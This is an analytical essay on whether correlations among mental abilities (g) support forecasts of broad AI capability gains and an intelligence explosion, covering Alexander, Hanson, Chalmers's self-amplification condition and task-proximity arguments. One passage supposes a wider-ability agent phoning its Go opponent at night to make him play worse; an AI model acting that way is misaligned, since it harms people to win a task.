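The blogger Scott Alexander wrote Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) in reply to people who think that predictions about superintelligent AI treat intelligence as a mysterious essence. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A word like "strength" is useful if the abilities it covers correlate. Mike Tyson would beat Alexander's grandmother at lifting, boxing and gripping, so we can simply say that he is stronger.
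2. Mental abilities correlate across people, which psychologists summarise as g.
3. They also go together across species and across generations of AI systems. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 on both the verbal and the mathematical parts of the SAT, the American college admission test.
4. Larger networks, cleverly arranged and trained on more data, do better at a very wide range of tasks.
5. A large enough network will therefore be smarter than humans in many ways, though perhaps not in every way.

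The premise about people supports the conclusion only if the human pattern carries over to AI systems. Alexander could drop this premise because he also has direct evidence about AI.

The evidence from people is weaker than he suggests. He compares the correlation of 0.72 between the two parts of the SAT with the correlation of 0.76 between the grip strengths of a person's two hands. But both parts of the SAT are long written exams, and the average correlation between mental tests in Carroll's survey was only 0.29. If someone scores two standard deviations above average on one test, their expected score on the other is 1.44 standard deviations above average with a correlation of 0.72, but only 0.58 with a correlation of 0.29.

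Alexander's example of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, gives a better idea of how strongly human abilities usually correlate. Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test, which is very high but much less exceptional than his chess. If his chess talent was one in a billion, or about six standard deviations above average, a correlation of about 0.4 between chess and IQ would predict that score. One person can't establish a correlation, but Alexander is right that the example shows both how much abilities go together and how much they can differ within one person.

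Differences between people are also weak evidence about whether larger networks are smarter. Alexander gives a correlation of about 0.2 between brain size and intelligence, so brain size accounts for about 4 percent of the variance in intelligence. Comparisons between species support the link between size and intelligence more strongly, and the record of AI systems supports it more strongly still. Alexander cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which is that adding computing power and training data has worked better than programming human understanding into a system. The later finding that the general factor of AI benchmarks rises with model size is consistent with this.

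Alexander uses the argument to defend the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help build smarter AI systems, which then build even smarter ones. He compares it to a box of steroids shut so tightly that only strong people can open it, and the steroids then make them stronger. Similarly, a network that designed better chips than people do could help produce a larger network. He claims only that the idea is coherent, not that an explosion will happen.

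### Whether g depends on a shared architecture

Some critics reply that human abilities correlate largely because people have roughly the same architecture. Nearly everyone can see, remember last week, use language and control their body. AI systems can lack any of these abilities, so the critics don't expect the human correlations to hold for AI systems in general. They think it makes little sense to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car.

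Their main example is an imaginary "football quotient", which combines a written test on the rules with a physical test on the pitch. Scores on the two tests would probably correlate among people, because people who play football learn the rules. GPT-4 would have done very well on the written test but couldn't have taken the physical one. A trained monkey might have managed some of the physical test but none of the written one.

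The critics are right that a missing component can weaken a correlation. Suppose one general ability determines how well AI systems do on both text and picture tasks, so the scores correlate perfectly. If the average score is three standard deviations above zero, and a random half of the systems can't process pictures and score zero on them, the correlation drops to 0.30. If developers then add vision to the systems that lack it, the correlation returns to 1. The objection therefore depends on which components systems currently have. GPT-4 could not have controlled a robot on a pitch, but Claude Fable 5.2 does fairly well at controlling a simulated one.

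A shared architecture can produce correlations only if something else differs between individuals. One commentator on this exchange suggests the design of nerve cells, which is much the same throughout one person's brain but varies between people. A person with better cells would then do better at everything. This is a common-cause explanation of g, and it has the usual problem that nobody has found the cause. For AI systems, the commentator expects the amount of computation to play a similar role. That is more plausible, although in Kearns's data tasks were still fairly strongly correlated after removing the effect of model size.

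### Hanson's "betterness explosion"

Even if AI abilities do correlate, it doesn't follow that there is one quality an engineer could raise to improve them all. The economist Robin Hanson made fun of this idea in a 2011 post called *The Betterness Explosion*. In the discussion of it on Overcoming Bias, he equated a comprehensive theory of intelligence with a comprehensive theory of "betterness", and said that "theories of betterness can exist, but are unlikely to add great power". The argument he opposes has this structure:

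1. Mental abilities correlate in people, and they will in AI systems too. (This premise depends on the pattern carrying over.)
2. Abilities that correlate share one underlying quality.
3. Anyone who learned how to raise that quality would raise all the abilities.
4. An AI system that learned to raise it in itself would therefore get better at everything.

The second premise is the weak one, because other good things also tend to go together. Richer people, for example, are healthier on average and live in better houses, but nobody expects to find a single quality underlying wealth, health and housing that could improve all three.

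A reader reasonably objected to the comparison, saying that better tea and better cars have no mechanism in common, whereas a mechanism behind all intelligent behaviour is conceivable. But correlations can't show that such a mechanism exists, or how far an improvement would spread. If tasks correlated at 0.4 because they shared elements, as in Thomson's model, an engineer who strengthened all the elements behind one task by the same amount would improve every other task by about 40 percent as much. If the same correlation came from a common cause, improving that cause would help all the tasks, but extra practice at one might not help the others.

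*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which Hanson later responded to the argument from g. He notes that people who expect one powerful innovation in AI design often cite the common factor in IQ. He attributes that factor to many distinct modules contributing to each task, and he compares the brain to a city, where the overall plan matters less than having many capable parts. This explanation resembles process overlap theory, and the human data don't favour it over a common cause. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that the studies Hanson cites are weaker evidence than Hanson's wording suggests.

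Hanson's view still allows AI abilities to rise together. A larger network can improve in many areas at once, just as a growing city can get more of everything without a new plan. Hanson also thinks that progress in algorithms mostly follows progress in hardware, which is close to Alexander's view. Hanson mainly disputes the prediction that one small team will find a secret improvement and quickly overtake the rest of the world.

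Sceptics sometimes rely on the human pattern too. A commentary on Econlib, an economics website, points out that adults with high IQs don't usually get smarter over time, even if they study intelligence for a living. This counts against self-improving AI only if AI systems resemble people in this respect. They probably don't, because engineers can rewrite a program and test modified copies of it, which a person can't do with their own brain.

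### Chalmers's condition

The critic who compared computation to g also thinks that the argument for an intelligence explosion needs only a bundle of separate capacities, though it becomes slightly weaker. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, had already worked out such a version. He doubted that a measure of intelligence that correlates with particular capacities in humans would necessarily do so in artificial systems. He therefore replaced intelligence with two capacities, G and H. For example, G could be programming ability and H a kind of reasoning that people care about. (This G has nothing to do with the G that biologists use to compare species.)

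1. G is self-amplifying: people can create systems with more G than they have themselves, and systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more.
2. Among the resulting systems, G loosely tracks H.
3. Unless something prevents it, G and H will therefore both rise far above human levels.

Neither premise requires human g to carry over. The second does require a link between two capacities in AI systems, and Chalmers defines it exactly. G(a) is the amount of G that system a has, and G′(a) is the largest amount of G in any system that a could create. G is self-amplifying relative to us if G′(us) > G(us) and if, for any two systems a and b in the line of descent that starts with us,

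G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b) whenever G(a) > G(b)

Each system in that line has more G than the one that created it. G loosely tracks H if, for every level of H, there is a level of G above which all systems in the line exceed that level of H.

If people have a G of 1 and can build a system with 1.1, that system can build one with at least 1.21, and so on, so G exceeds 100 after 49 generations. If H grows only as the square root of G, a hundredfold increase in H requires a 10,000-fold increase in G, which takes 97 generations. But if H equals G/(G + 1), H never exceeds 1, so G doesn't loosely track H and no number of generations can produce a hundredfold increase in H.

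A correlation describes systems that someone has measured, whereas loose tracking is a claim about systems with far more G than any of those. Programming and reasoning could correlate at 0.9 among today's systems even if reasoning later levelled off, or they could correlate negatively today and rise together later. The correlations between human abilities therefore can't establish Chalmers's condition, and AI systems could meet it without showing similar correlations.

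Chalmers's argument also couldn't easily use g in place of G. His definition of self-amplification compares ratios, but psychologists measure g by how far a person is from the average, and an IQ of 150 doesn't mean 1.5 times as much intelligence as an IQ of 100. Chalmers accepts that changing the scale can make the argument fail. He asks for a scale that fits our intuitive judgements of intelligence, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

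He also makes the second premise easier to satisfy in two ways. First, G has to track H only in some type of system that people could build, not in all of them. Second, G can track the ability to create systems with H instead of H itself. For example, skill at design might not make a system happy, but it could help the system create happy ones. With the second change, H rises only if the designers choose to create such systems.

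Chalmers considers it an open question how closely the capacities that matter will correlate. He thinks a more likely obstacle is a lack of motivation, including deliberate decisions not to build more capable systems. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* instead criticises the assumptions about growth. If one generation improves by 10 percent, the next by 5 percent, the next by 2.5 percent and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent, however closely H follows G.

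Some real attempts at self-improvement have stalled. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses EURISKO, an AI program that could change its own rules, including its rules for changing rules. After a while it stopped finding useful changes. Hanson's example is Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team built computer tools partly to help it build better tools. The team was far ahead of its time but did not become radically more productive, even at improving its tools. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that the improvements did too little to increase the team's own abilities. He may be right, but in that case a capacity can help to improve itself without meeting Chalmers's condition.

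### How close two abilities are

Some AI researchers ask how much a designer would have to change in a system that can do one task to make it do another. A system that can drive blue cars can almost certainly drive red ones, and its designers would have to take special measures to prevent this. The same reasoning counts against a proposal to make AI safe by teaching it only how to do good things, if harmful tasks require much the same skills. The argument has four steps:

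1. To do task X well, a system has to solve certain subproblems, such as steering and predicting what other drivers will do.
2. Task Y consists mostly of the same subproblems.
3. The system solves them in a general way, without shortcuts that work only for X.
4. A small change is therefore enough to make it do Y.

None of this relies on correlations between people, but supporters of the argument do use humans as evidence that very different tasks share subproblems. An ancient Greek would have seen little in common between commanding a ship and forging iron, but both require breaking a long plan into steps and correcting errors along the way. Supporters infer that the shared part is large because humans are better than chimpanzees at many such skills. The Fly-Q argument relies on the same comparison between two species, which can't identify the cause of the difference. Hanson thinks the main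 difference was the ability to save knowledge that had previously been lost when its owner died. If so, humans may have become better at many skills mainly because they could learn each one from other people.

The game of Go is a counterexample to the third step. People use general abilities to play Go, and some predicted that only a general intelligence could play it better than humans. The specialised program AlphaGo did so without those abilities. It could plan only within the game. An agent with wider abilities might have phoned its opponent in the middle of the night to make him play worse the next day, but nothing AlphaGo had learned brought it closer to making a phone call.

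The serious disagreements are about less obvious pairs of tasks, such as whether a system could be a brilliant engineer but a poor judge of people, or answer questions well without being able to act on its own. Researchers could measure how close two abilities are by counting how many examples a system trained on task X needs to learn task Y. If it needs 1,000 and an untrained system needs 100,000, training on X has supplied most of what is needed to learn Y. The result may depend on which task comes first, since a general agent might learn Go quickly even though learning Go is poor preparation for anything else.

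A strong correlation across systems can't replace this measurement. As in the resource-allocation model, programming and chemistry scores might correlate at 0.9 only because developers with more compute train their systems more on both.

### What would count against each forecast

Long-run growth gives a reason to expect broad progress that doesn't depend on g or shared subproblems. Humanity has become better at almost every task, and the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years over the past century, compared with roughly every thousand years in the farming era. If this growth continues, machines will probably outperform people in more and more areas. But those machines could each be specialised, so this forecast doesn't predict that any one system will have all these abilities.

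| Forecast | What it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system with a high IQ score will have the other abilities of people with that score | Human g has to carry over | High-scoring systems often fail at tasks that most people can do |
| One discovery will raise every ability | A single cause in AI systems, comparable to psychological g | Each improvement in design or training helps with only a few kinds of task |
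| More compute and data will raise most abilities | Neither g nor shared subproblems, as long as each ability gets enough of the increase | Larger systems get better at some tasks but not at many others |
| A system that can do X will soon learn Y | Shared subproblems, solved in a general way | Training on X doesn't reduce the training needed for Y |
| AI systems that design better AI systems will raise H far above human levels | Not g, but self-amplification and loose tracking, which shared subproblems could help to produce | Each generation improves by less than the one before, or H levels off as G rises |
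| Machines as a whole will outperform people in more and more areas | Neither g nor shared subproblems, only continued growth | Progress slows for a long time in most areas |

If the next few generations of AI systems improve at both programming and chemistry, that won't settle which of these forecasts is right. A single cause, shared subproblems, or extra compute divided between two unrelated skills could all produce the same result. As with the general factor of AI benchmarks, developers could learn more by varying the mix of training material while keeping total compute fixed. If extra programming examples made a system better at chemistry, the two skills would probably share something the system can learn from either, though this alone wouldn't show that the same thing helps with every other task.
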